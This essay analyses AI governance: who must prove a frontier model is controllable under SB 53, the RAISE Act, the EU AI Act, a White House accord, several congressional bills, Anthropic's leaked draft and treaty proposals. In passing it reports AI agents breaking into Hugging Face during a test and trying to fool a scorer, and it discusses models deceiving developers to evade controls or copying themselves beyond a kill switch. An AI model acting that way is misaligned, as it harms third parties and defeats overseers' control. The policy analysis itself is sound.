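No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to persuade a regulator, before release, that people can control its model. California and the EU require developers to produce evidence, and New York will from January 2027. Several proposals in Washington would go further. They stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

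| Measure | Status | Who produces the evidence | Standard | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer | No pass mark for safety | Developer may release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developer | No pass mark for safety | Developer may release |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developer | Under the Code, risks the developer finds acceptable | Developer should hold back, but the Commission must justify stepping in |
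| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer, for auditors and its own board | Controls that work as intended | Company decides |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, since revised | Developer and licensed verifiers | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Government loses |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Developer and independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standard | Developer may release unless the government blocks the model |
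| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developer and independent verifiers | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | No release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer and government evaluators | Standards set by the government | Unclear |
| Anthropic's October draft | Leaked, to be revised | Government, in court | The court decides afresh | Developer may release |

### Evidence without a pass mark

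California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions, along with the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, and that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

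A developer could therefore publish a report admitting that it did not know whether it could control a model, and legally release the model the same day. Hiding that doubt would be illegal. The law also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they decide what those frameworks promise. A company that had promised to hold back such a model would have to keep its promise or change it openly.

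New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

State incident-reporting rules can also miss a loss of control that causes no harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions of a critical incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report their attempts to fool the scorer, but it is doubtful that the break-in alone would have counted. The July version of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives'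 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it hurts anyone. This rule is better if the purpose is to learn about control before a disaster.

Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told the Senate in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards, and that the government, not the companies, should set them. Their letter would require the evidence to meet a minimum standard but leaves the government to decide how high that standard should be.

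### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts one burden of proof on developers. If a company trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model is powerful enough to create systemic risk. Unless the company convinces the European Commission that its model is an exception, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

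Companies can comply with the EU AI Act by following the Code of Practice of July 2025, which lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. This promise is the closest thing in force to a burden of proof about controllability, but each company writes its own criteria and judges whether it has met them, as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework.

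The burden shifts to the Commission when it wants to intervene. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also ask the company to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", a standard well short of proof that the model is dangerous. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

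Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so nobody has much experience of how strong its evidence has to be.

### Voluntary on paper

The American government has so far relied on agreements with AI companies. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

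The accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. Independent board members receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. This burden of production is fairly demanding, but the evidence goes to people the company hires or appoints, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. If an auditor could not tell whether the controls worked, the company would decide what to do next.

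Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The text allows that the government may one day make the measures law.

In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline falls under a voluntary accord, so a company that missed it would apparently break its commitment but not the law.

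But the companies may have less freedom than these documents suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If that is right, a company can in theory decline a review and release its model, but in practice it waits until officials are satisfied. Like the tactical burden in a trial, this pressure exists even though no law has moved the burden of proof. A developer in this position has no legal standard to meet and no formal ruling to appeal. The public can't tell whether officials want strong evidence of control or a quick assurance, and officials could want different things from different companies.

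### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI proposed by members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if the developer has reduced it enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is nearly the threshold formula in legal language. If the expected benefits are large, it could allow far more risk than the limits in *Affirmative safety*.

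Licensed private organisations would make this judgement for the largest developers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable risk. If a model it had assessed later proved too dangerous, it would lose the licence unless it could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. The bill therefore puts a burden of proof on verifiers that, read literally, may be as hard to meet as a developer's would be, because nobody has a method that ensures acceptable risk from loss of control.

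According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would require only a preliminary finding and last 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order".

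The Secretary would have to show a catastrophic risk, but not that a disaster was likely. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including the model evading its developer's control. The risk must also be present or impending, which is much easier to show for a model that is already breaking into banks than for a plan to train a superintelligence next year. A final order would lapse unless the Secretary made a new finding, so the restrictions would end if the doubt continued. Similarly, before 1962, a drug could go on sale if the FDA had not reached a decision.

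Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Her new version drops the provision overriding state laws, which many Democrats had opposed. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it is the only one of the three bills under which unresolved doubt alone would clearly keep a model off the market. But this requirement would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test, before release.

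The SAFE AI Act comes closer to that problem. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and again before release. Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The draft seems to put the burden of proof on developers by requiring models to meet government standards, but it also seems to put it on the government by letting the Secretary of Commerce block a release that appears unacceptably dangerous. If tests on a new model are inconclusive, the model presumably fails if it has to meet a standard, but goes ahead if the Secretary has to find danger. The final text will have to specify which rule prevails.

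The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, the target Narayanan recommends. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position might then win damages without proving that the developer had been careless, though that depends on the final wording.

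Most of these measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, well after the time when Amodei feared that agents might be able to take over the internet. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but Jacobs's office says it is for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", so the government would have to make the case against a model until the other measures began.

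All three bills depend on tests that may not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose evaluations and audits would rely on methods that nobody had yet developed. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensed verifiers in response to the same problem. It acknowledges that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a system safe, and predicts that a licensed profession will attract the money and talent to find out. That may happen, but until it does, the rule for doubtful cases will matter more than the tests.

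### Switches, studies and a ban

Some narrower bills address only one part of controllability, or only evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill addresses stopping a system more directly than most of the others, but a developer could demonstrate such a switch on an obedient model without showing that it would work on one that had copied itself elsewhere.

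The U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a testing programme so that Congress could base its decisions on empirical results. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own, so the government would gather evidence itself instead of relying on the companies. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the monitoring bill as a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

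At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Hashim and Irwin call this position radical but say it is gaining support. They do not expect any of the bills they describe to pass in 2026, and later ones will need some Republican votes even if Democrats control Congress. Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that combines a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. However, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state laws. A duty of care normally requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and if something goes wrong, a court usually decides afterward whether the company took them.

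### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why many AI safety advocates were angry. Under the bill, to stop a dangerous model, the Department of Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

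Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. A judge who had just heard evidence of a catastrophic risk would be very unlikely to overlook that harm, but only the developer's lawyers could cite a sentence in the statute to support their side.

Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act both put the burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model and defend the order at a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court first, and the model would stay in use until then unless the court granted a temporary order.

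The draft would override frontier AI laws such as California's and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The demanding federal procedure would replace these state powers, which is the basis for Calvin's claim that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is today. Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model or a competent evaluator, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

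Involving a court has some merit. Hashim thinks the draft reads as if it were written by a company that a capricious administration has targeted, and a government that can halt a model without court review could use that power against a company it dislikes. But a quick review *after* the order, as in the FRONTIER Act, would protect the company while exposing other people to less risk. Some of the draft's other provisions were better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

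Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Amodei's legislative principles, published about six weeks after the leak, partly did so by giving the government broader power to block models.

### Between states

A national regulator can order a company to stop, and the company has to obey even while it disputes the evidence, but no regulator has that power over the United States or China. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". On this view, a state may do what no rule forbids. If governments cannot agree whether people could control superintelligence, each remains free to build it or to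 let its companies do so.

International law limits this freedom when one state's activity endangers another, but international courts have been reluctant to reverse the burden of proof. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove that a mill on their shared river would not cause serious damage. The International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help interpret the two states' treaty but did not reverse the burden. It also held that a state must assess the environmental effects of an industrial project beforehand if the project risks significant harm across a border. If courts treated AI in the same way, a worried state could insist that a rival assess the risks of a superintelligence project, but to have the project stopped, the worried state would have to prove the danger.

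A government that wants a treaty has to persuade every country whose participation matters. Suppose a treaty needs five countries, and each will sign only if it puts the chance of losing control of AI above 10%. Their estimates are 40%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The average is 22%, more than twice the threshold, but the treaty fails because the fifth country's estimate is too low. A five-member parliament with the same estimates could pass the restriction by four votes to one. Advocates of restriction therefore usually face a heavier burden of proof between states than within one, even if everyone applies the same threshold. The UN moratorium on driftnet fishing also depended on members' votes.

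A treaty can reverse the default once it is in force. In 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the July FRONTIER Act begins to apply, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members would track AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. People could keep using existing AI applications that are safe.

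The limits in MIRI's draft would last until AI development could proceed without risking misuse, instability between countries, or extinction from misaligned systems. Proof of controllability alone would not meet this condition. A company that proved it could control a superintelligence would have addressed the extinction risk but might have increased instability, since a rival government might fear a controllable superintelligence more than a faulty one. A member that wanted to lift the limits would have to persuade the others, so the burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to build.

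That burden would last only as long as the members stayed in the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country has to state its reasons, but it judges them itself. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. A government convinced that it could control superintelligence might leave an AI treaty in the same way, without having to prove that it could.

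Members of an AI treaty would also need a rule for who bears the burden of proof when they suspect cheating. If inspectors cannot account for some chips, either the accuser has to show that a secret project exists or the accused has to show that it doesn't. Putting the burden on the accuser would let a country run a secret project for as long as it stayed hidden. Inspectors would find less concealment if the accused bore the burden, but that burden can be impossible to meet. In 2002 the UN Security Council demanded a full declaration of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the American government treated the gaps in Iraq's answer as evidence of hidden weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring continuous records of chips from the factory onwards, so that both sides had evidence before a dispute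 began.

Governments have not agreed to anything like MIRI's draft. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026), but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. They thus accept a light burden of production and remain as free to build as before. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

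Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the request in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Guterres cannot impose such a framework, and if the year passes without agreement, every country keeps the freedom it has now. A treaty already in force could instead set a deadline after which a limit would take effect unless the members agreed to lift it.

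The United States and China would have to lead MIRI's coalition, but the American president currently does not want to. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his position on 2 October, three days after he signed the accord with American companies, and noted that he held this position despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Evidence that people could not control superintelligence might change his mind, or his successor's. Until then, advocates of a treaty have to convince both governments that the danger is real and that the other would keep its word.
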